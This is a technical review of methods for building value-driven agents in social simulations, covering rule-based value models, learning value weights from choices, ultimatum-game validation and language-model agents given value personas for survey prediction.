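The preprint mistakenly defines the most urgent value as the one with the *lowest* urgency score. After 10 steps, an agent that followed this rule would work on power, which is well above its mark, and ignore universalism, which is below its own. The rule should pick the highest score, as the surrounding text implies. The published version repeats the error. The simulation's code is public, so anyone reusing the model can check which rule the code applies.

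To use this method, a modeller must supply the trees, the importance scores, the size of every action and the speed of the drain. A survey can help only with the importance scores. The speed of the drain matters because at 10 units per step, the figure in the published version, the same agent would need to return to universalism after 3 steps instead of 6.

### Two fishing villages

Adults in the village choose a job every month, and four times a month they decide whether to donate and whether to take part in an event. The council spends taxes and donations on the school, the factory and social care. Heidari and colleagues compared two versions of the village over about 20 simulated years. Both had self-direction and tradition at 50. One had power at 80 and universalism at 30, and the other had power at 20 and universalism at 70.

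In the universalist village, nearly every fishing job was filled almost all the time, and people satisfied universalism by donating. The power-seeking village had fewer fishers, people held on to well-paid jobs, and the number of commercial events was always at its maximum.

Most of this follows directly from the trees. If fishing serves universalism and the villagers need more universalism, more of them will fish. But no tree shows why more people in the power-seeking village took outside jobs. That village had fewer fishers, so less fish reached the factory and the factory had fewer vacancies. Factory work serves tradition and outside work serves self-direction, and those two values were equally important in both villages. The difference came from the shortage of factory jobs, though someone who saw only the job figures might conclude that the power-seeking villagers cared more about self-direction.

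Heidari and colleagues present these runs as a validation of the framework, meaning that the model should reproduce known relations between variables. For example, they expect a society that cares more about universalism to be less likely to harm the environment. Yet the universalist village catches the most fish. Whether that does harm depends on the fish stock, and *Fishery village with values*, a thesis about a similar simulated village in Iceland, examines overfishing directly. The runs show that the mechanism works and that values can have indirect effects through the job market. They use no data from a real village, so they can't show that real fishers choose their jobs this way.

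### Weighing whole plans

With the tanks, an agent acts on one value at a time and ignores the harm its action does to other values. A villager who gives money away, for example, loses nothing from the power tank. *No Pizza for You* (Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, 2017) uses a method that considers all the values at once. Its agent is a robot that orders and serves meals to an elderly person in line with that person's values. The robot can serve toast, a frozen meal, or pizza from a local shop or a cheaper multinational chain.

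The robot compares complete plans, from choosing the food to eating it, because a choice at one stage affects the others. Pizza lowers health by 5, for example, but walking to the local shop raises it by 4. The robot will walk only if the weather is good, and the chance of that is 50%, so the expected loss of health is 3.

Each of the four values has a target and a current level, and the level falls over time if nobody does anything for it. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest total of

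salience × (target − level after the meal)²

counting only values that are still below their targets. Salience is how much a value matters for the goal at hand. Squaring gives large shortfalls extra weight, so a value that is 40 points short counts four times as much as one that is 20 points short. A value above its target earns nothing extra.

In the main example, all targets are 100 and all values are equally salient. The person has had plenty of treats lately (desire is at 110) but is short on health (50), wealth (80) and especially sustainability (20). These are the levels after each meal and the totals the formula gives.

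| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen meal | 120 | 60 | 73 | 35 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 115 | 40 | 79 | 40 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 130 | 47 | 60 | 28.5 | 9,521 |
| Chain pizza | 130 | 45 | 70 | 15 | 11,150 |

By this formula, the frozen meal is the best option by a wide margin. But Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza, which the formula says leaves the person slightly worse off than before the meal (9,300). The formula and the reported example can't both be right. Their other results make more sense. When all four values are equally pressing, the program picks the frozen meal, which is also the best option under the formula if every level starts at 80. When money overrides everything else, the program picks toast.

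The method requires more input from the modeller than the tanks do: every possible plan, the effect of each plan on each value, the targets, the salience of each value for each goal, and a rule for how fast satisfaction fades. None of these numbers in the meal example comes from data. The program is also slow, taking 0.23 seconds to choose one meal. At that speed, a daily decision by each of the 256 households of La Seu would take about six hours to compute for a simulated year, and a single decision by each of 1.6 million simulated residents of Barcelona would take more than four days on one machine. For a large population, a modeller would probably have to compute the best plan once for each type of situation and reuse it for similar agents.

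### Shifting priorities and changing values

Both methods let an agent's priorities shift while its values stay the same. After a month of donating, a villager's universalism tank is full, and power takes priority for a while. Salience lets priorities vary with context. Cranefield and colleagues mention someone who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on their birthday. Health can have low salience for the party and high salience for the trip to buy the cake, so the person eats it but walks to the bakery instead of driving.

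A bigger step is to give an agent different weights in different contexts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues imagine a driver who normally favours efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. They leave this for future work, but like the idea because each set of weights would remain easy to read, unlike a neural network covering every situation. The modeller would also have to define where one context ends and another begins. With enough contexts, the agent could reproduce any behaviour, so its values would no longer explain what it does.

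In all these cases, the agent goes back to its old behaviour when the situation does, which wouldn't happen if its values had changed. A model of value change needs a rule that alters the importance scores or targets. Cranefield and colleagues deliberately keep the targets constant for an agent's whole life. If the population ages during the simulation, the right rule depends on which explanation of the age gap in values the modeller accepts. De Wildt and van de Poel instead model value change at the level of a whole society.

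The limits that Heidari and colleagues put on importance scores could form part of such a rule. Suppose an agent has universalism at 60 and power at 50. If a flood raises its universalism to 75, power has to fall to 35 or less to keep the total of the two within 110, and benevolence and self-direction each have to be at least 55. This matches the pattern in the value-change studies that Steinert describes. Modellers would still need evidence to set the size of the first change.

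A good reason to change values sparingly is that if they change with every event, they can't explain why a household still refuses to water its lawn after three different tariffs.

### Learning values from choices

Much of this depends on numbers that modellers make up, so it would help to learn them from behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the grounding from comparisons in which someone judges which of two options serves a value better and by how much. They then observe an agent's behaviour and look for the weights that would reproduce it.

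They tested the method on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. In one test, firefighters had to balance professionalism against saving lives no matter what, and the method recovered their weights almost exactly. In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned values correctly predicted at least 95% of the drivers' preferences between routes, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, and the method estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Fast roads in this network also save fuel, so a driver who only wants to save time chooses much the same routes as one who also cares about the environment.

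The error matters little while the roads stay the same, because both sets of weights lead to practically the same routes. But a policy experiment changes the roads. Suppose a new speed limit creates a route that is equally comfortable, uses four fewer units of fuel and takes one unit of time longer. The real driver would avoid it, since they give time a weight of 0.67 and fuel a weight of zero. The learned driver would take it, because the fuel saving (4 × 0.148 = 0.592) outweighs the extra time (0.447). The simulation would then overstate how many people accept slower roads to help the environment, even though it had predicted their earlier choices almost perfectly.

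*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses data from 388 real Swiss train travellers, who each made nine choices between two routes. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The method sorts the travellers into groups and learns one set of weights for each group.

| Group | Travellers | Main weights | Choices explained |
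| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | Cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

The three groups together explain 84.5% of the choices, compared with 80.7% for a single set of weights. The gain is modest, but the groups seem to reflect real differences between travellers. Although the program hadn't seen the purpose of any trip, people on business trips make up 23% of the time group and only 9% of all travellers, and people on shopping trips are twice as common in the cost group as in the whole sample.

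The large comfort group is less convincing. The researchers defined each value themselves, and counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route was better on only one of these, they used the program to determine which was more comfortable. The program also had access to each route's price and travel time, so "comfort" could include any other reason people had for choosing a route. The researchers suspect something like this happened, because when they treated everyone as a single group, the program gave comfort nearly all the weight. A modeller who accepted the result would simulate a Swiss population that hardly cares about ticket prices.

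The researchers also partly chose the number of groups, since the program always used as many as they allowed. Two groups scored best on their main index, but they settled on three because two explained hardly more than one. A modeller of Swiss travellers therefore need not stop at three.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the grouping method to long sequences of actions and have it query the agents during learning. On simulated firefighters, the new method matched 96.8% of the agents' preferences, against 92.2% for the strongest existing method. On simulated drivers with 14 different sets of weights, it matched 90.8%, against 89.0%, using only four to six groups.

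The comparison with their 2025 method is more useful for anyone who builds simulations. That method matched 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences, but agents that acted on what it had learned behaved incompetently. It had learned to judge the sequences of actions in its data, but it misjudged the new ones that arose when agents acted for themselves. A good score on recorded choices is therefore not enough for a simulated resident, which has to act for years in situations that no survey covered.

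Even with learning, someone has to list the values, provide judgements about which options serve them, collect the choices, and set the maximum number of groups. The judgements are the hardest to obtain. Each simulated firefighter in the 2026 study provided 600 comparisons and each driver 800, half of them for testing, before answering the extra questions. No council will get that many from its residents. The Swiss study instead calculated the judgements from the routes, so the researchers decided what each value meant and the travellers supplied only the weights.

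### When values should give way

Heidari and colleagues say that people explicitly consider their values mainly in large decisions, such as moving house, changing jobs or adopting a greener lifestyle, while goals and norms govern everyday behaviour. Cranefield and colleagues likewise say that people make many decisions by following norms and long-term goals, which they chose based on their values. Even so, the fishing villagers consult their values about once a week before deciding whether to donate.

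For everyday water use, **habit** is the better default. An agent can repeat what it did yesterday until something prompts it to reconsider. The La Seu model works roughly like this, with weekly consumption and bill information as the prompt. The modeller has to choose the prompt, and a household that reconsiders every week will respond to a tariff much sooner than one that reconsiders only when the washing machine breaks.

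Needs should come before values. In their work on individual value systems, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let needs and goals decide only when two options serve an agent's values equally well. That is acceptable for a driver comparing two routes, but a household following the same rule could stop cooking to protect the river. The simplest remedy is to remove any action that leaves a basic need unmet before considering values, much as the La Seu model protects essential water uses.

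The right place for norms is less obvious. In the procedure of Heidari and colleagues, values filter the actions first and norms choose among those that remain. Suppose everyone in the fishing village expects everyone else to donate. A villager whose most urgent value is power is left with only one action, giving nothing, however strong the norm is. If norms came first, the same villager would always donate, and values would matter only where the village had no expectations. A modeller who wants simulated people to feel the conflict between values and norms has to let the two compete, for example by counting the neighbours' disapproval against keeping the money. This requires one more number, which the modeller could at least ask about in a survey.

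## Testing value-driven agents against human behaviour

Every rule that turns a value into an action is a claim about how people behave. A modeller who makes universalist agents take shorter showers assumes that real universalists do too, or at least more often than their neighbours. Psychologists have measured how well values predict behaviour, which gives modellers an idea of how much values should affect what their agents do. Few researchers have directly compared the decisions of value-driven agents with those of people.

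### How strongly values predict behaviour

Some values are more closely linked to behaviour than others. *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly linked to the behaviours that express them. The links were moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. A model that gives all ten values the same influence would therefore exaggerate the effect of benevolence. Norms may explain the difference, since most people help their friends whether or not they rate benevolence highly.

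*Using Culture and Identities to Improve Models of Action* (Miles, 2015) compared 25 countries, using the answers of 47,537 people to the European Social Survey. It reduced Schwartz's ten values to the two broad oppositions of his circle and tested them against 15 behaviours that people reported, such as praying, voting, doing housework and watching television. In the average country, at least one of the two oppositions predicted 59% of the behaviours. The figure ranged from 27% in Hungary to 87% in Germany, while chance alone would produce about 10%. Values predicted at least one behaviour in every country, and each behaviour in at least six countries, so Mercuur and colleagues are only loosely correct when they cite this research as showing that values predict 15 behaviours in every country.

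Most of the effects were small. For example, the effect of self-transcendence on caring for people outside one's household ranged from zero to 0.18, depending on the country. If two traits correlate at 0.18, about 56% of people who are above average on one are also above average on the other, compared with 44% of everyone else. A model in which people with above-average self-transcendence always help and everyone else never does would greatly exaggerate this difference.

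For six behaviours, including voting, divorce and dishonesty, an opposition between values had a positive effect in some countries and a negative one in others. A modeller who borrows a rule from another country may therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Values also predicted more behaviours in countries with more personal freedom, which fits the idea that norms and laws compete with values, although this trend was only just statistically significant.

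The effects are more useful to a modeller than their size suggests. Miles compared people of similar age, income, education, religion and political orientation, so the effects show what values add to the information already in a synthetic population.

*Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (Joyal-Desmarais, 2024) used four datasets covering 176,216 people in 78 countries, and looked at motives and personality traits as well as values. People focused on others scored higher on helpful behaviour and attitudes and lower on harmful ones. This pattern was very consistent across countries. People focused on themselves tended to score higher on both, but the link with helpfulness varied considerably between countries. By contrast, villagers who act on the value of power never donate in Heidari and colleagues' simulated fishing village.

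A value's effect on behaviour may also depend on how important that value already is to the person. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, note that research has usually found weak to moderate links between values and behaviour, and propose that the links are stronger among people who consider the value more important. If so, an extra point of universalism should change the behaviour of a committed environmentalist more than that of someone who hardly cares about nature. A rule that gives every extra point the same effect would not reproduce this difference.

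Imprecise questionnaires hide part of the link:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the value score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Miles's self-transcendence scale had an alpha of 0.53, so a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.18 even with a perfect measure of behaviour. If a modeller copies survey scores into agents, the lower figure describes how well those scores predict behaviour, because the copies contain the same errors as the originals.

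### Reported and observed behaviour

Someone who values helping others may remember helping more often than they did, which would make the link between values and behaviour look stronger in self-reports than it is. Miles cites research in which, on average, 90% of people's reports agreed with official records, but the remaining errors could depend on people's values.

Miles therefore ran an online experiment in which participants made a real decision. They answered questions about their values and later received ten tickets for a real raffle. They could give any number of the tickets to the next participant, who had none. Miles also asked them to remember a number, which was easy for some (20002000) and hard for others (24601358). The hard number was meant to leave people too distracted to think their decision through. The analysis covered 907 people.

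Values had a clear effect among the distracted participants but not among those with the easy number. In the distracted group, the estimated chance of giving away fewer than five tickets was 44% for people with low self-transcendence and 23% for people with high self-transcendence. The chance of giving exactly five was 34% for the low group and 50% for the high group. The difference between distracted participants and those with the easy number is less certain than the effect among distracted participants, because it was no longer statistically significant when Miles weighted the sample to resemble the US population.

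If the contrast is real, it complicates the advice of Heidari and colleagues, who expect people to consult their values mainly in large decisions, because here values guided a small, hurried one. Miles suggests that people with time to think may find reasons to keep the tickets, but might still deliberately follow their values when choosing a spouse or a career.

*Values psychological perspectives* (2015) adds that values are unlikely to influence behaviour if they don't come to mind. A household may care deeply about the river and still take long showers because its members don't think about the river while showering.

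Values also seem to affect behaviour largely through opinions. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* reports an experiment in which people's values predicted their hypothetical choices, but had no further effect once the researchers accounted for how attractive people found each option. A modeller whose agents act on both values and opinions could therefore count the same influence twice.

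### Four kinds of player

Mercuur and colleagues tested complete agents against human decisions in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. Their human data were 5,950 demands and replies from five of the six experiments in a meta-analysis by Cooper and Dutcher. A typical experiment had 16 proposers and 16 responders, who kept their roles and played a new anonymous partner each round.

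The researchers compared four kinds of simulated group:

- **Self-interested learners** care only about money. Each one keeps a score for every possible demand from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 100. It picks a demand with a probability proportional to its score, then adds the money it earns to that score. Responders learn in the same way which demands to accept.
- **Value-driven agents** weigh wealth against fairness and don't learn.
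- **Norm-driven agents** do what they think others expect. A proposer demands the midpoint between the lowest demand it has seen rejected and the highest it has seen accepted. A responder accepts anything up to the average demand it has seen.
- **Mixed groups** contain some agents who always follow their values and others who always follow norms.

Each value-driven agent has a personal number *d*, which is how much more it cares about wealth than about fairness:

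importance of wealth = 1 + 0.5 × d

importance of fairness = 1 − 0.5 × d

An agent that cares more about wealth must therefore care less about fairness. This is stricter than Schwartz's theory.

If an agent receives an amount *r*, it satisfies the two values to these degrees:

satisfaction of wealth = r ÷ 1,000

satisfaction of fairness = 1 − |500 − r| ÷ 500

The satisfaction of wealth rises steadily with the amount. The satisfaction of fairness is 1 for an equal split and falls to 0 if one player gets everything.

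### Why the combining formula matters

The agent needs a formula that combines the two satisfactions into one score, so that it can choose the demand that scores highest. The obvious candidate is a sum weighted by the importance scores.

Each extra 100 demanded above 500 raises the satisfaction of wealth by 0.1 and lowers that of fairness by 0.2. Demanding more than 500 is therefore worthwhile only if wealth is more than twice as important as fairness, and in that case every increase up to 1,000 is worthwhile. The agent therefore demands either half the money or all of it.

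Mercuur and colleagues preferred a formula that divides by the satisfactions:

score = − importance of wealth ÷ (satisfaction of wealth + 0.5) − importance of fairness ÷ (satisfaction of fairness + 0.5)

The constant 0.5, which appears in the follow-up study *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, prevents division by zero. Under this formula, a loss of fairness matters more to the agent when little fairness is left, so the agent demands something between half and everything. These are the best demands under the two formulas.

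| Importance of wealth ÷ importance of fairness | Weighted sum | Divide formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 500 | 525 |
| 1.5 | 500 | 609 |
| 1.9 | 500 | 657 |
| 2.1 | 1,000 | 676 |
| 3.0 | 1,000 | 743 |
| 5.0 | 1,000 | 830 |

Two agents with almost the same values, 1.9 and 2.1, make nearly the same demand under the divide formula, but under the weighted sum one offers an equal split and the other offers nothing.

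The researchers also considered a third formula, which subtracts each value's satisfaction from its importance. With the formula as published, the importance scores don't affect the choice, and every proposer would demand nothing.

Noriega and Plaza also use weighted sums, as do Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues. Weighted sums are less of a problem when an agent chooses between a few fixed options, such as two routes to work. But if a household chooses an amount, such as how much to water its lawn, and its satisfactions change linearly with that amount, a weighted sum will tend to make it choose an extreme.

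A responder uses the same scores to choose between accepting an offer and rejecting it, where rejection counts as perfectly fair but brings no money. Under the divide formula, a responder that gives wealth and fairness equal importance rejects offers below about 17% of the sum. If fairness is twice as important as wealth, the responder rejects offers below 25%.

### One round of play

People presumably learn how to share money long before they enter a laboratory, so Mercuur and colleagues let the simulated groups play until their behaviour settled, then compared it with the first round of human play. The learners needed about 500 rounds to settle and the norm-driven agents about 15, while the value-driven agents needed none because they never change.

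| Players | Average demand | Standard deviation of demands | Demands accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 562 | 129 | 81% |
| Value-driven agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Self-interested learners | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Norm-driven agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

On average, the learners demand about as much as humans do, but for a different reason. The learners keep their demands moderate because responders reject so many of them, whereas human proposers ask for only slightly more than half even though responders accept most demands.

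The norm-driven agents stayed close to the random behaviour they began with. From other starting points, they could reproduce human demands, but their acceptance rate always settled at about 50% or 100%. Adding norm-driven agents to the value-driven ones did not improve the results either. Up to half the group could follow norms without making the average demand unrealistic, but the acceptance rate stayed realistic only within a very narrow range.

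The value-driven agents match both human averages, but probably not the distribution of human demands. With the settings that produced these results, the divide formula makes nearly two-thirds of proposers demand exactly 500, half the total, and none demand less. Mercuur and colleagues describe human demands as normally distributed, with an average of 562 and a standard deviation of 129. Under that distribution, almost a third of people would demand less than 500.

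### Ten rounds of play

Over ten rounds, human proposers gradually demanded slightly more. Responders accepted slightly less at first and then more again. Mercuur and colleagues started the agents with the human first-round figures and compared the following rounds to see whether the agents would change in the same way.

The value-driven agents couldn't reproduce any change. The learners missed the human averages but reproduced some of the rises and falls. The norm-driven proposers made demands inside the 95% confidence interval for human play in almost every round. But the acceptance rate of the norm-driven responders fell to about half after the first round. Each responder had seen only one demand, which became its limit, and about half of the next demands were higher.

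No mix of value-driven and norm-driven agents fully reproduced human play. With about 10 norm-driven agents among the 32, most averages were within the human range, but the agents still did not reproduce the rise in acceptance after round five. Demands were closest to those of humans when most agents followed norms, while acceptance was closest when most followed values. Mercuur and colleagues warn against concluding that people propose by norms and respond by values, because the two results come from different runs. Responders in a group with many norm-driven agents may accept less often simply because they face higher demands.

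### Why the match is calibration

The value-driven agents' 561 and 82% were fitted to the human results, so they are not predictions. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 mixtures of agents, with averages of *d* from −2 to 2 and standard deviations from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.01, and kept the mixture whose results were closest to the human averages. It had an average *d* of −0.55 and a standard deviation of 1.14, so the typical agent cares more about fairness than about wealth, though no survey showed that the human players did.

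This is calibration, because the researchers set the model's two adjustable parameters using the same data they then compared it with. With two parameters to fit two averages, a close match is not very surprising. It is still some evidence for the model, since the self-interested learners couldn't match both averages at any setting the researchers tried. But the learners had only one adjustable parameter, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair.

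Mercuur and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on these settings. They suggest checking the settings against data on how values vary between people and how many people follow norms, and interviewing players about their reasons. *Simulating Human Routines* (Mercuur, 2021) distinguishes between validating a model's inputs, its mechanism and its outputs. The ultimatum-game study compares only the outputs with data on the players. The study's code is public, so others could add the missing data.

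*Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms* tried a different mechanism, in which every agent blends the two motives:

demand = weight × demand based on values + (1 − weight) × demand based on norms

The researchers calibrated this model to the first and tenth rounds together, but it came close to human demands only in the first. In that round, the agents demanded 558 on average and the humans 562. By the tenth, the agents had raised their average demand by 89, to 647, and the humans by only 22, to 584.

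Anyone who reuses this model should also check its published settings, which give the weight on values an average of −0.6, although the weight must lie between 0 and 1. The researchers seem to have swapped the settings for the weight and *d*. Swapping them back gives *d* an average of −0.6, close to the original −0.55.

Even a perfect match with human behaviour wouldn't prove that the agents have the right values. In the same study, an artificial observer that knew the exact formula tried to work out each simulated proposer's weights from its demands. With up to four rounds of data, an average of 69 combinations of weights fitted equally well. After ten rounds, the observer could narrow the weights to a single combination for only 57% of proposers. This would be harder with real people, whose formula the observer doesn't know.

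### What a stronger test needs

In a stronger test, researchers would measure the players' values with a questionnaire some days before the game, so that a bad round couldn't influence their answers about fairness. Each agent would then get one player's profile. Researchers would still have to estimate how strongly the value scores affect demands, but they could do so with half the players and then predict the other half's demands without further adjustments.

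Predicting behaviour in a different game would be harder. The value-driven proposer does not account for the chance that the responder will refuse, so it would demand just as much in the dictator game, where the other player must accept any offer. People usually keep more for themselves in that game, so the model would probably fail. That failure would suggest that part of the "fairness" in the fitted weights was really human proposers' fear of rejection.

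The results also need a baseline for comparison, such as a model whose agents have only demographic attributes like age, income and education. If that model predicts behaviour equally well, the values add no predictive power.

Another baseline shuffles the value profiles among the agents, which preserves the group's overall mix of values but no longer matches each agent to its own profile. Researchers can repeat the shuffle 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled profiles predict as well as the true ones. If that happens fewer than 50 times, the advantage of the true profiles is unlikely to be luck. Shuffling only among people of the same age, income and education is a stricter test, because the shuffled profiles then preserve whatever can be predicted about people's values from those attributes.

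The shuffle would not test the averages in the ultimatum-game study, because its value-driven agents differ only in *d* and meet at random. The shuffled group would still demand 561 on average and accept 82% of offers. To pass the test, a model has to predict what particular people or groups will do.

La Seu would be a good place to try this, because the water company already meters every household. Researchers could survey households before a new tariff, calibrate the model on half of them and predict how the others respond. The survey would need to be large, since it takes about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10. If all three versions of the model predict the town's total water use equally well, a council that cares only about the total could do without individual value profiles, but one that wants to know whose bills will rise would still need to know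 which version predicts households best.

### Partial tests so far

No published simulation appears to have given agents the measured values of particular people and then predicted behaviour held back from calibration better than both baselines. Some studies do part of this. Miles's raffle experiment, for example, measured values first, recorded an actual decision and accounted for other characteristics, but it tested a statistical link, not a simulation.

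Von Hoene and colleagues tested their simulated Virginians against outside data. Agents copied from whole survey respondents matched the data slightly better than agents whose attributes were assigned by demographic cell. But the copied attribute was an intention to get vaccinated, which is much closer to the behaviour than a value is. Copying a general value such as security would probably improve the match less.

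Researchers who use language models as agents have begun to include such baselines. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), agents given only demographic descriptions scored 56.65 on tests of behaviour, while agents given the best type of persona scored 58.55. *MetaPersona* (2026) also uses a demographics-only baseline. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) strips personas down to demographics and swaps agents' memories, but compares the results only with other agents.

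## Language-model agents with assigned values

The agents in the ultimatum game chose their demands with a one-line formula. Many newer simulations instead describe a person and a situation in words, send the description to a language model, and treat the reply as the person's decision. This saves the modeller from writing rules, but makes the agents' values harder to set and check.

### Text in place of rules

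In Heidari and colleagues' fishing-village model, a reader can trace an agent's decision to fish to the branch that links fishing to universalism. An agent run by a language model has a persona, such as "You care a lot about nature and little about money", but the modeller doesn't specify which actions serve nature. That link is implicit in what the language model learned from its training text. If the water bill rises, the language model may have the household take shorter showers, buy a new washing machine or complain to the council, which no household in the La Seu model could do.

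With language-model agents, the modeller no longer has to foresee every action, and agents can argue with one another in ordinary sentences. But the grounding is implicit, so the modeller cannot read it directly and can only sample it by running one persona through many situations and changing one value at a time. The strength of a value also becomes vague. Anyone can calculate the effect of raising universalism from 60 to 70 in the tank model, but the effect of changing "important" to "very important" depends on how a particular language model responds to those words.

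*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which draws on about 150,000 queries, reports that models' answers also vary when researchers repeat a question. It therefore treats a model's values as a distribution rather than a fixed point. A single run is weak evidence of how an agent would usually behave.

Simulations with language-model agents can still use written rules. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) turns a plain-language request into a simulation program built from 26 basic operations, such as creating an agent, sending a message or transferring money. Only one of the 26 uses a language model to make a decision. Restricting programs to these operations made them more reliable. When five models wrote programs for 193 test tasks, the best and worst models' scores differed by 26 points out of 200, compared with 67 when the models wrote all the code freely. However, the scores measure only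 how well the simulation is built, and the agents' decisions still depend on the model that makes them.

### The values a model starts with

A language model produces opinions even without a persona, whereas a rule-based agent with an empty profile has no basis for choosing. The model's default opinions can distort the answers it gives when it is assigned a persona.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) located those opinions on a map that Inglehart developed with Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A person's place depends on their answers to ten World Values Survey questions. When the researchers asked a model to answer as a typical human, its answers fell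 in the map's Catholic Europe region.

They then had twelve models predict the average answers of ten countries to 35 other questions. With the "typical human" instruction, the predictions were off by 12.4% of the answer scale for the United Kingdom and 21.3% for Jordan. On a scale from 1 to 10, those errors are 1.1 and 1.9 points. Someone simulating Catalonia therefore probably starts with a smaller error than someone simulating Jordan. But residents of a Catalan town also differ from one another, so a single default can match at most a few of them.

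According to *Do LLMs Have Values?*, advanced models don't reflect the diversity of human values because developers deliberately train them to be stable, controllable tools. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that such training makes models worse at predicting how people behave in long games. If this explanation is right, better assistants will not automatically make better simulated people.

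### One respondent, described in different ways

*ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a full description of one survey respondent, which makes a useful test case. The respondent is 45, was born in Hungary, lives with a partner, has a master's degree and a middle income, and works part-time for a public institution. Their politics are exactly in the centre. They think the country's first priority should be order and its second a greater say for the people, so they would count as mixed on Inglehart's index. They would welcome more respect for authority but think it very bad to have a strong leader who ignores parliament.

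A **demographic persona** contains only a person's age, country, education, work and income. Early studies of simulated survey samples, such as *Out of One, Many* (Argyle et al., 2023), used this method. The model has to infer beliefs from these facts, for example what a 45-year-old Hungarian with a master's degree believes.

A **value persona** states a person's beliefs directly. Abels and colleagues rewrote each of a survey respondent's answers to the ten map questions as a sentence beginning with "You", gave the model all ten sentences, and had it answer the other questions as that person. They repeated this for respondents sampled from each country and averaged the results. These are the average errors of the twelve models, as a percentage of the answer scale.

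| Instruction | Ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical human | 16.4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Country only | 15.4 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Demographic persona | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Value persona | 10.8 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

Naming the country made the predictions for Iceland worse, so even a country label can't be assumed to help. The value personas helped most where the models' defaults fitted worst, and cut the gap between Jordan and the United Kingdom from 8.9 points to 3.9. The improvement was smaller with GPT-5.4, the most accurate of the twelve models, whose error fell from 11.6% with demographic personas to 9.8% with value personas.

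Part of the gain comes from the overlap between the map and the test questions. For example, the map covers attitudes to religion, and the test included questions about how often people attend services and how much they trust churches. Predicting water use from the same ten sentences would be harder. The researchers tested only survey answers, and they claim accuracy for populations, not for individuals.

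If the Hungarian's persona mentions only respect for authority, a model may wrongly infer a preference for strong leaders. Abels and colleagues therefore told the model that wrote the persona sentences to include hedges against such inferences. Opposition to homosexuality, for instance, should not imply conservative views on everything. Personas without these hedges produced clearly larger errors.

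Adding information about values can make predictions worse. The sentence based on the post-materialist index, for example, improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. A modeller can find such problems by leaving out one sentence at a time and checking the results against a real survey.

The language of the prompt can also affect how closely agents match real people. In *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agents with demographic personas in English and in the personas' own languages. The native-language agents came closer to real survey results in 13 of 21 countries. The countries where English did slightly better were mainly Spanish-speaking, so a simulation of a Catalan town would be worth testing in Catalan, Spanish and English.

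### Life stories and expert summaries

Ten sentences leave out most of what a long survey records. Du and colleagues instead give a model up to 232 of a respondent's answers and have it turn them into a **life story** addressed to the respondent as "you". They then use three separate prompts to have the model predict how the person's thinking, feelings and habits would each lead them to answer a new question, and a fourth to combine the three replies.

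In a test on 100 respondents with four models, the story method predicted between 41% and 50% of the answers exactly, compared with 19% for guessing. Looking up the three most relevant earlier answers instead gave between 25% and 47%. The story method's gain over this ranged from 4 to 16 percentage points, but three answers give a model little information. Pasting all 232 answers into the prompt also did worse than the story method, with 28% to 44%.

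The story itself may not be responsible. When the researchers kept the four prompts but replaced the story with the original answers, accuracy fell on two models and rose by about one point on the other two. The average error size grew on all four models, though only slightly on two. With DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of the four, using the story or the original answers made little difference.

The model can also introduce mistakes when it writes a story. The Hungarian's story says in one sentence that the respondent is not a member of a labour union and is actively involved in one. It ends by calling them "critical of corruption and inequality". The respondent did report a lot of corruption, but they also preferred incentives for individual effort to more equal incomes, at 8 on a scale of 10, so the model seems to have added the complaint about inequality. A simulated resident with this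 story might support a tariff that shifts costs to the rich, while the real person might well oppose it.

*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to interpret a respondent's answers before building a persona from them. The model plays 14 sociological experts, one for demographic facts and 13 for areas such as religion, security and political culture. Each expert summarises the answers in one area, and the summaries form the persona. An expert on political culture could connect the Hungarian's answers and describe someone who wants order within an elected government.

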